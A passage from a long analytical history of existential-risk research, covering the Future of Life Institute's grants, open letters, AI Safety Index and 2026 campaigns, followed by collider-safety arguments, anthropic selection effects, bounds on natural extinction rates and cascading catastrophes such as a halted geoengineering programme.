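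The letter was easy to sign because it did not ask anyone to slow down or stop, so a signature doesn't show that someone feared superintelligence. But leading AI researchers had now signed a statement about safety alongside Yudkowsky, which is the kind of change Price had hoped respectable institutions could bring about. The subject might have become respectable without the conference, since "Superintelligence" had come out a few months earlier and companies were already investing heavily in AI.

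### Musk's money and the first grants

Within two weeks of the conference, Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He said he agreed with the leading AI researchers who were saying safety was important. He already advised the Cambridge centre and had praised Bostrom's book, so the letter probably did more to convince him that there were researchers worth funding than to change his mind about safety.

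CSER (2015) announced that most of the money was for technical research and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy. Applications opened on 22 January. By the end of March, Tegmark (2015) had reported in *AI grant results* that about 300 applicants had requested a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals.

Musk had capped this first round at $6 million, to be spent evenly over three years. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because its staff thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. On 1 July the institute announced 37 projects that would share about $7 million, and kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for the most promising areas.

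*New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) describes several of the projects. Three teams would study how an AI system could learn what people want by observing what they do. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University would work on systems that explain their decisions, and Dietterich would work on systems that detect situations their designers had not foreseen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received money to study how to align a superintelligent system with human values.

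The other subjects included the economic effects of AI and human control of weapons. The weapons project received $136,000, and a new policy centre run by Oxford and Cambridge was to get $1.5 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that the funder's staff were impressed by the round's proposals and thought the review panel had been fair both to mainstream academics and to people already working on AI safety. But they found far fewer very strong proposals in the first stage than the institute's figures had led them to expect. They also considered it somewhat risky for an all-volunteer organisation to run such a programme.

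The institute had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Some applicants wondered whether so little money was worth the effort, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why so few of the chosen projects dealt with deep learning, the technique of training large neural networks on data. In hindsight this was a serious gap, because today's most powerful AI systems all use deep learning.

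The number of applications supports the founders' claim that researchers will take up a neglected danger once someone creates a place for it, but it does not show how much new research the money paid for. Academics often adapt existing plans to new funding, and Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California. Over five days, AI researchers from universities and companies met economists, lawyers and philosophers to discuss what responsible development of AI would require. The institute turned their discussions into the Asilomar AI Principles, twenty-three short statements on research, ethics and long-term risks. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known deep learning researchers, signed them.

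The Future of Life Institute's *Our history* describes the principles as among the earliest and most influential of their kind. It says California unanimously adopted legislation supporting them in August 2018, though this was a resolution that placed no duties on AI companies. The principles may also have influenced the AI guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which are not binding either. People who disagreed about much else could accept the principles partly because doing so did not require anyone to change anything.

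The institute also began trying to persuade the public. In November 2017 it released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about small autonomous drones that kill people, which has had more than 100 million views. More than 5,000 people and organisations signed its 2018 pledge that machines should never decide to take a human life, and it has campaigned for a treaty ever since. Treaty negotiations had still not started by September 2026, when the institute co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross and others. Ministers and UN officials there called for negotiations to begin that November.

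### Buterin's donation

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute cryptocurrency that it recorded as worth $665.8 million. The gift was unconditional and more than sixty times the size of Musk's. The institute put most of it into an endowment and used the rest for grants on existential risk, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. The institute announced a $25 million grant programme that July.

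The sale may have raised less than the recorded value, because selling a very large amount of a cryptocurrency can push down its price. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* does not say how much the sale raised. It does show that the institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than ten times what the Cambridge centre received from its two Templeton grants for six years of work.

The institute gave $26.7 million of this in grants to other charitable organisations. It spent $6.5 million on contractors and professional fees, $5.8 million on media and outreach, and $5 million on its own staff. An academic centre would usually spend most of its budget on salaries, but the institute spent more on media and outreach than on its staff.

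The institute no longer needs to raise much money. Its income in 2023 was $624,714, of which one person gave $600,000. In 2025 it again did little fundraising and used its endowment to cover the difference. It refuses money from governments, large technology companies and companies trying to build human-level AI, including Musk's, although Musk paid for its first grants.

Buterin has no role in the institute's decisions. Tallinn, a past donor, is one of five directors and must follow the same conflict-of-interest rules as the others. The endowment protects the institute from the pressures that weakened the Oxford group, but it also leaves few outsiders able to stop the institute from making a mistake.

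### The Swedish grant

In January 2023 the Swedish magazine Expo reported that the institute had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. Expo's headline called the group "pro-nazi" and mentioned Musk's funding of the institute.

Tegmark replied that the institute had not known about the newspaper's positions when it made the offer. He said it discovered them during background checks a few months later and revoked the grant immediately. If so, the checks worked, but the institute should have found out what the newspaper published before promising money to its foundation. The sum was tiny compared with the endowment, and the episode mainly suggests that in 2023 the institute did not yet have adequate procedures for managing so much money.

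### From a pause to a ban

Two months later the institute published its best-known open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the pause, the labs to use the time to agree on safety rules, and governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused.

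According to Longterm Wiki, more than 33,000 people signed the letter, including Bengio, Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Among the signatories, Musk feared an existential catastrophe, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was more concerned about AI-generated propaganda. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a paper that the letter cited, objected that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and drew attention away from harm that AI was already doing.

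The labs did not pause. Musk had predicted this, and went on to develop large models at his own company, xAI. The institute had more success reaching politicians. In October 2023 US Senate leader Chuck Schumer invited Tegmark to a forum on AI regulation. The European Union included general-purpose systems such as GPT-4 in its AI Act, as the institute had urged. But Tegmark had testified on that subject a year before the letter, and ChatGPT had made politicians interested in AI, so it is hard to say what the letter itself changed.

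In October 2025 the institute went further and organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. Unlike a six-month pause, the ban would have no fixed end date.

The signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates. In a poll released with the statement, 30 per cent of American adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, 34 per cent would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported development without regulation. The figures come from Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, which disclosed that the institute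 funds Transformer's publisher.

Many people in the technology industry and the US government have opposed such pauses as unjustified and bad for economic growth, according to CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*. The leading companies kept trying to build superintelligence. In 2015 the institute had needed the support of AI researchers, whose names would reassure other scientists, but ten years later it wanted supporters whom voters would recognise.

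### Grading the companies

Since November 2024 the institute has published the *AI Safety Index*, which grades AI companies on how they manage risk. The July 2026 edition assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Staff collect public documents and send the companies a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then grade each company in each area, and the institute averages their grades.

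| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Of the eight companies in both editions, four received a lower grade in July and only Meta improved. The reviewers especially criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development if their systems approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

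A panel of experts, including academics from Canada, the United States, Britain and China, sets the grades. But the institute chooses the experts while campaigning for a ban on what several of the companies are trying to build. One of the experts, Russell, helped to organise the 2015 conference. Each expert can weigh the indicators differently, so small differences in score mean little. The list of abandoned promises is more useful than the grades because readers can compare a company's old policy with its new one.

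The index has not yet made companies keep those promises. Several have published fuller safety frameworks, but legal deadlines in the United States and Europe gave them another reason to do so.

### The campaign of 2026

In January 2026 the institute invited about ninety political, religious and community leaders to a private meeting in New Orleans. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), attendees did not know who else was coming until they walked in, and conservative academics sat next to trade unionists.

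The result was the Pro-Human AI Declaration, released on 4 March. It contained 34 principles under five themes, including keeping humans in charge and preventing the concentration of power, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). Its supporters wanted a ban on superintelligence until it was proven safe, compulsory testing of consumer products before release, and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. More than a million people had signed it by September.

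The institute also launched a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for AI regulation. In Florida it agreed to help state agencies train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or partners. These harms are very different from the extinction risks of 2014, although the institute presents its work on both as part of one campaign for human control.

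Nearly 300 people attended the Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September, where the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke one after the other. Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and hoped that the American and Chinese presidents would agree on a pause. Bannon wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American labs and restrict the exchange of chips and knowledge with China. WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported little sign that the two agreed on how to regulate AI. A broad coalition can attract attention, but this one would probably split over any treaty with China.

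The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). Leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had also called for a slowdown by then, three and a half years after the labs ignored the institute's letter. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, rejected a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. Sanders introduced his bill that month, but it has not become law.

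After the November midterm elections, Michael Kleinman (2026), the institute's head of US policy, said in *Statement* that the "pro-human movement is winning" and that voters had embraced candidates who promised to regulate AI. He cited no results or polling, and the institute had spent the year campaigning for such regulation.

### Work on other dangers

The institute still lists biotechnology and nuclear weapons beside AI as its focus areas, and it has worked on both. In 2017 it gathered support from 3,700 scientists in 100 countries for the UN treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined. In 2023, the year of its grant to the Cambridge centre, it released a video simulating a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. In 2024 it joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in an open letter about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and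 AI.

The institute's annual Future of Life Award has gone almost entirely to people who dealt with older dangers. The first winner, in 2017, was Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who helped prevent nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Later winners included people who fought smallpox, biological weapons and damage to the ozone layer, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. The 2022 award went to eight people for work on nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause.

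The Future of Life Institute's programme is now much narrower. In December 2026 all four recent projects on its home page were about AI, as was nearly every item advertised in its newsletters that year. It used to call itself a "global think tank" and now claims to be the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, although the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is fourteen years older. Its accounts divide spending by type of cost rather than by danger, so they don't show exactly how much goes to AI.

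The institute's current work on other technologies often concerns their connection with AI. Its 2023 film *Artificial Escalation* is about the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems. It also funds work at the Federation of American Scientists on how AI could affect nuclear and biological weapons and cybersecurity. The federation's *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* describes more than a year of discussions on these connections, which led to a meeting in Washington in May 2026. This work is still cross-disciplinary, since it needs people who understand weapons and people who understand AI. But it leaves out dangers in which AI plays no part, such as a volcanic eruption that ruins harvests.

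## Particle accelerators and the natural rate of extinction

Physicists had to judge the odds of a world-ending accident long before any of the centres existed. In the 1940s some feared that an atomic bomb might burn up the atmosphere, and half a century later physicists had to consider whether a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Philosophers at the Future of Humanity Institute studied the collider problem, and later worked with biologists on how often natural causes alone would wipe out a species like ours. Their papers are a good test of the founders' claim that rare disasters raise the same problems of method in every field.

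### The atmosphere and the atomic bomb

Edward Teller warned in 1942, at a meeting of physicists in Berkeley, California, that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, but it also heats the surrounding air so much that nitrogen nuclei might begin to fuse. Fusion releases energy too, so if each reaction heated enough air to start others, the burning would spread around the world.

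Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of the bomb project, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, another senior physicist on the project. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the trip to the summer of 1942, while Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates it to July 1943. Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated that the chance was very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first test in July 1945.

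A year later, in a classified report, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose. Hot electrons give off X-rays, which carry energy away through the air instead of heating more of it. The three found that the losses always exceeded the gains, but the margin shrank at high temperatures, and they left some doubt about much larger bombs. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions, without directly telling the experimenters why. As Wiescher and Langanke explain, the measurements showed that fusion was even less likely than the 1946 report had assumed.

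According to a popular story, told by the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959, Compton would let the project proceed only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million. Bethe called the claim nonsense and said ignition was impossible. Philip Ball, who recounts the story in Nautilus, wonders how much of Buck's interview with Compton really took place.

Bethe was right that an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. But when physicists call something impossible, they mean it is impossible if their theory and arithmetic are correct.

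### Colliders and cosmic rays

Colliders smash particles together at almost the speed of light. Two of them caused public alarm: the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, and the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva. Critics had three disasters in mind:

- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. A violent enough collision might then create a bubble of lower-energy space, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
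- **Strange matter.** Some physicists have speculated that matter containing "strange" quarks could be more stable than the ordinary kind. A small lump of it, called a strangelet, might convert the nuclei it touched until the whole Earth had changed.
- **Black holes.** A collision might produce a microscopic black hole that swallowed the planet.

The main reason to think colliders are safe comes from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars. Many of these collisions are more energetic than any in a collider, yet the Moon has survived them. Martin Rees, who later co-founded the Cambridge centre, and Piet Hut first used this argument in 1983 to address the fear that a collider could trigger vacuum decay.

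The argument from cosmic rays has to be modified to cover strangelets. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the debris keeps moving fast and may pass through the Moon without doing anything. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the debris can be slow and has more time to react with its surroundings. Physicists therefore turned to collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Any strangelets from these collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode. The physicists used the observed number of exploding stars to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

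The argument over the LHC was mostly about black holes. Physicists expected any that formed to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed this radiation, and two theorists had proposed using colliders to test for it. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with several arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. Several theories imply that the black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that got stuck in the Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

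### When the calculation may be wrong

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked what a reader should believe after seeing a safety report like this. The report's risk figure holds only if its argument is sound, so their formula also includes the risk if the argument is flawed. Bostrom later took up this formula.

Take an invented report that puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and that the risk is one in 10,000 if it is:

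Total risk = (10^-9 × 0.999) + (10^-4 × 10^-3) ≈ 1.01 × 10^-7

The total in the example is about one in ten million, roughly 100 times the stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. It would barely change even if the risk were zero when the argument is sound. At the institute's 2008 conference, Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), although physicists had published no such number.

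The correction matters only when the stated probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. If the stated risk is 10 per cent, the correction might raise it to 10.001 per cent, a negligible difference.

Ord and colleagues used retracted papers to estimate how often scientific arguments fail. In a large database of biomedical research, journals had retracted about six papers in every 100,000. Under a statistical model, the estimated rate would rise to between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Biomedicine may be more prone to error than physics, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

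Arguments can fail in their theory, their model or their calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats its interior. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. Eight years after Teller and his colleagues had concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, physicists at Los Alamos predicted that the Castle Bravo bomb would release the energy of four to eight megatons of TNT. It released 15 because their model left out the decay of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

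The strangelet calculation for RHIC took about 30 steps. If each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, which is more than a million times the stated risk. The chance of a disaster would be lower than 0.3 per cent, because most errors in the calculation would not mean that the collider was dangerous.

The total risk therefore depends mostly on the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, and that figure is a guess. If it is one in a billion instead of the example's one in 10,000, the total falls back to one in a billion and the correction disappears. Ord and colleagues concede that "we really have very little idea" what value to use. They asked instead how small it would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive, and the safety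 argument had one chance in 10,000 of a serious flaw, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified so low a figure, and wanted a group from several disciplines to study the question before the collider started.

Physicists could reply that cosmic rays limit this last number, because such collisions have already happened in nature and the stars have survived, whatever is wrong with the physicists' theories. A hidden flaw is much less likely to undermine the conclusion when a second argument supports it without sharing the first one's assumptions, which is why the Giddings and Mangano paper was so much stronger than a single calculation would have been. Ord and colleagues praised it for this, and recommended independent arguments as a general remedy, along with a "red team" that tries to show there is a danger. So the physicists were already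 using the best remedy when the philosophers recommended it. The formula shows why independent arguments help, and why a figure like 10^-40 should reassure nobody, but it can't be used to calculate a better figure.

### What survival proves

The cosmic-ray argument seemed to have another gap. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that people cannot infer much from their own planet's survival, because nobody is alive on the planets that were destroyed. Because of this observation selection effect, all observers would find that their own region of space had been spared, even if disasters sterilised a typical region every 10,000 years.

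For most of the feared disasters, there is evidence besides Earth's own survival. Life on Earth does not depend on Neptune, and astronomers can tell from the planets' orbits that none of them has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Stars more than ten billion years old are also common. Vacuum decay is the exception, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would reach us as soon as we could see it.

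Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date at which the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If disasters were frequent, few regions would last long, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. Let τ be the average time before a disaster strikes a region. The chance that the region survives until time t is then e^(-t/τ). They multiplied this by an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date to find which formation dates observers should expect for each value of τ. The calculation does not depend on the unknown time that intelligent life needs to evolve.

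The chance of finding a planet that formed as late as the Earth would be under 5 per cent if τ were below 2.5 billion years, and under 0.1 per cent if it were below 1.1 billion years. They concluded that such disasters happen at most about once every billion years. The Brookhaven safety review had suggested that natural collisions would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, so the annual risk from accelerators is at most 10^-9 ÷ 10^3, or one in a trillion.

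*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, which appeared the same month, objected that the Earth's formation date cannot be used to estimate the rate of planetary catastrophes in general. The calculation assumes that a disaster also stops new planets from forming in the region later. Hostile robots colonising space, one of the dangers on Tegmark and Bostrom's list, would be more likely to attack existing planets than to wait a very long time for new ones to form. The objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would leave nowhere for a planet to form.

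RHIC had already run for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published. Ord and colleagues treat the episode as proof that experts can overlook a serious flaw in an important safety argument, though it is now disputed whether there was a flaw. If there was, the episode looks like the kind of success the centres' founders hoped for, in which a philosopher's idea exposes something specialists had missed.

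### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

The same reasoning applies to the human species. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) starts from fossils showing that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The species survived volcanoes, asteroids, natural diseases and natural dangers nobody has thought of during that time. One calculation can therefore put an upper bound on the combined risk from all natural causes without listing them.

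If the chance of extinction is r in every year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(-rn) when r is small. If r is 1 in 14,000 and n is 200,000, rn is about 14.3 and the chance of survival is about 6 in 10 million. If r is 1 in 87,000 and n is the same, rn is about 2.3 and the chance of survival is 10 per cent.

| Annual chance of extinction | Chance of surviving 200,000 years | Chance of extinction in a century |
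|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10^87 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 14,000 | about 6 in 10 million | 0.7% |
| 1 in 87,000 | about 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 870,000 | about 79% | 0.01% |

The one in a million in the second row is based on the exact rate of 6.9 × 10^-5, which is slightly lower than 1 in 14,000. "An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction" puts the natural rate almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. Using the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the limit to 1 in 870,000. The top row is the rate that Stern's team assumed for extinction from all causes, and natural hazards could account for only a small part of it.

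The 10 per cent in the table is the chance that humans would have lasted this long if the rate were 1 in 87,000. This differs from the chance that the rate is that high, which also depends on what one believed beforehand. The method assumes that the risk has stayed the same or fallen over time.

Other records are consistent with the result. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the highest cited estimate for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million species per year. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike roughly once every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, with one estimate putting them at one every 17,000 years, but people in southern Africa thrived through the largest of the past two million years, which occurred 74,000 years ago.

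This eruption rate, one in 17,000 per year, is 5.9 × 10^-5. That is below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limit of 6.9 × 10^-5, not above it as they write, and exceeds only their less cautious limits. They also give the chance of surviving 200,000 years with an annual extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 as one in 200 million, but their own formula gives about one in 485 million. Neither error affects the conclusion, but small errors are easy to miss in a published paper, as Ord had warned eleven years earlier.

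### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that selection effects distort the geological record more generally. Nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre-wide asteroid that hit the Earth in the last million years, because the impact would have left nobody to look for it. They called this gap in the record the anthropic shadow, and thought it leads scientists to underestimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares.

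Their example is an enormous eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years and leaves humans a 10 per cent chance of survival. Out of 100 such worlds, 50 have no eruption, and humans survive there. Humans also survive on five of the 50 worlds that have one. Only five of the 55 inhabited worlds, or one in 11, therefore have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, one in two, is 5.5 times as high. They concluded that the historical record should inspire no confidence at all when an event always kills everyone.

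A species may need a long history before any of its members can ask how long it has survived, since early humans could not date fossils. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of that delay. If the ability arises by chance in a single step, the highest extinction rate compatible with human survival rises only from 6.9 × 10^-5 to 8.3 × 10^-5, however slow the step is on average. This is because, under a very high extinction rate, the few species that produced scientists would have done so unusually fast, and those scientists would look back on a short history. The limit fails only if the delay is practically fixed at around 200,000 years. The researchers found this implausible, partly because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

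Critics have since argued that no correction was needed. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post from 2022, imagines a planet where past catastrophes affect the colour of the sky. Observers under a blue sky have probably had a quiet history, but once they have studied the geological record, they learn nothing more about the risk from the sky's colour. On this view, their own survival likewise adds no information beyond the record.

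Thomas (2024) develops the case in full in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Jack lives on an Earth where any eruption might have killed everyone, while Jill lives safely on Mars and studies the Earth's history from there. Jill can obviously estimate the eruption rate from the record, as she would estimate the bias of a coin from a series of tosses. Jack knows the same facts, so he should reach the same answer, even though he could not have been around to see a fatal eruption.

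The mathematics is short. Let p be the chance of an eruption in each period and q the chance that life survives one. The probability of seeing k eruptions in n periods, with life surviving them all, is:

C × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k) × q^k

C is the number of ways to arrange k eruptions among n periods. The survival term q^k does not contain p, so it doesn't affect how likely one value of p is relative to another. The best estimate of p is k/n, as it would be for k heads in n coin tosses. Ćirković and colleagues give the same expression in their paper.

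Their factor of 5.5 correctly describes what survivors would find if the rate were known, but scientists have to infer the rate from the record. Long survival is itself evidence that the rate is low. In the example, a world with a 55 per cent chance of surviving each period has only about six chances in a million of surviving twenty. Thomas shows that the evidence from survival exactly cancels the supposed underestimate.

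Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist, and admits that this is controversial. Philosophers who treat the number of observers as evidence in its own right may not accept it. But I find the comparison between Jack and Jill hard to answer, because a critic would have to say what Jill knows about volcanoes that Jack does not.

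If Thomas is right, Tegmark and Bostrom corrected an error that did not exist. The fact that no vacuum decay has reached us in 13.7 billion years would then support a stricter limit than theirs, an average of at least 4.5 billion years between disasters instead of 2.5 billion. The 2019 limits would stand without adjustment. This weakens the best example of philosophers finding a mistake that physicists had missed. The founders were right that the same problem of inference arises in particle physics, geology and the study of species. But philosophers took almost twenty years to work out whether it was a problem, and the estimated risks were low either way.

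### Natural and anthropogenic rates

A low natural rate of extinction does not show that the risk from human activity is high. Even if the chance of natural causes ending humanity this year is below one in 87,000, the chance of people doing so could be one in a hundred or one in a billion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that their limits do not cover nuclear weapons or man-made climate change, and Tegmark and Bostrom exclude disasters that only new technology makes possible. Some natural hazards also fall partly outside the limits, because air travel spreads diseases and a government might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack.

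Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless think that anthropogenic risks are probably greater. This needs separate evidence, and they cite President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 were between 1 in 3 and even. If 1 nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their highest limit for natural causes. But the 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and 1962 was an exceptional year. Averaged over the eight decades since 1945, the same risk is about 1 in 240,000 a year, lower than both limits based on *Homo sapiens* alone.

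Humanity's survival since Hiroshima is a poor guide to technological risk because the record is so short. At an annual extinction risk of r, the probability of surviving n years is e^(-rn). Over eighty years, this falls to 10 per cent only when r reaches about 1 in 35, so the record rules out only annual risks above about 3 per cent. The same 10 per cent threshold gives a limit of 1 in 87,000 a year for natural extinction.

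## Disasters that spread through shared systems

Researchers can learn little about technological risk from eighty years of survival, so some try instead to work out how one disaster would lead to another. If the centres' founders were right about the gaps between disciplines, working across them should be especially useful for studying these chains of events. A climate scientist may know what would happen if a programme to cool the planet stopped, and an expert on nuclear war may know how a war could stop it, but neither has much reason to talk to the other.

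### Three steps for sorting a disaster

In 2018 Avin, Wintle and four other members of the Cambridge centre proposed a systematic way to look for such links. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* sorts disasters by the critical system they damage, how the damage spreads around the world, and the failures of prevention or response that let this happen. It counts a system as critical if disrupting it beyond some limit could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Its examples include the water and carbon cycles, the human body, ecosystems, food supply and power networks.

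A large asteroid impact illustrates the three steps. The impact throws up dust, which winds carry around the world. The dust blocks sunlight long enough to ruin harvests, so the critical system is food supply. The failures are that nobody could deflect the asteroid and that people had no other way to produce enough food.

The team then placed eight scenarios in a grid, according to the critical systems they affect and how the harm spreads: an asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption, a natural pandemic, an engineered pathogen, nuclear war, the collapse of ecosystems, weaponised AI, and a sudden end to geoengineering (deliberate alteration of the climate). Asteroids, super-eruptions and nuclear war overlap in the grid because each could darken the sky and cause famine. Avin and colleagues conclude that ways of growing food without sunlight may deserve more attention than they get when people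 plan for each disaster separately.

The third step, how prevention fails, did not fit into the grid. A pandemic caused by a country's neglect of animal health and one caused by a laboratory accident harm people and spread through airports in the same way, but they need different kinds of prevention. The accident alone might involve a careless worker, an understaffed laboratory and weak international monitoring, so adding every such failure would split each scenario into many.

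The team filled the grid with familiar scenarios, so the grid could not reveal a new danger by itself, and Bostrom and Ćirković had already noted the overlap between asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear war. Avin and colleagues hoped other experts would search the neglected parts of the grid for combinations nobody had considered, though they admitted even a complete search could miss some. The University of Cambridge listed the paper first among the centre's research in its 2021 submission to government assessors. But researchers can only find out whether a wide view reveals new dangers by following particular chains of events, and one group had already done this for the sudden end of geoengineering.

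### A cooling programme that stops

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, a year before the Cambridge founders announced their centre. The institute depends on grants, donations and occasional consulting. Its main project for several years was its "integrated assessment", a joint comparison of all the global catastrophic risks. The institute objects that most research analyses one risk at a time and so misses how risks affect each other. Baum had trained in optics and electrical engineering before taking a doctorate in geography with a thesis on climate policy.

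Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, apply this approach to stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. They cite estimates that it could cost as little as several billion dollars a year and take about ten years to set up, so a government alarmed by climate change might well try it. The disaster they describe then has four stages:

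1. The particles keep temperatures steady while greenhouse gases continue to build up.
2. A pandemic, a nuclear war or some other catastrophe destroys people's ability to go on spraying.
3. The existing particles fall out of the stratosphere within about five years. Temperatures rise by around 2 °C per decade, ten times the rate of warming when the study appeared, until they reach the level they would have had without the particles.
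4. The survivors of the first catastrophe have to cope with the second.

If many countries were able to do the spraying, a collapse would have to be enormous to stop it. Baum and colleagues judge that the Second World War would not have been enough, nor would the First World War and the 1918 influenza combined, because the United States and some other industrial countries kept their technical capacity. A programme run by one country would be easier to interrupt, but other countries could then take over the spraying and phase it out slowly.

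The greatest danger is to the food supply. Survivors in isolated farming regions would run out of fuel and fertiliser and have to farm by hand, as people did for most of history. Rapid warming would make farming by hand much harder. A few days of extreme heat at the wrong time can destroy a crop, and farmers without meteorology would not know what to plant each year and might not have the right seeds.

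Baum and colleagues also ask whether the particles would make humanity safer overall. In simplified form, their answer is:

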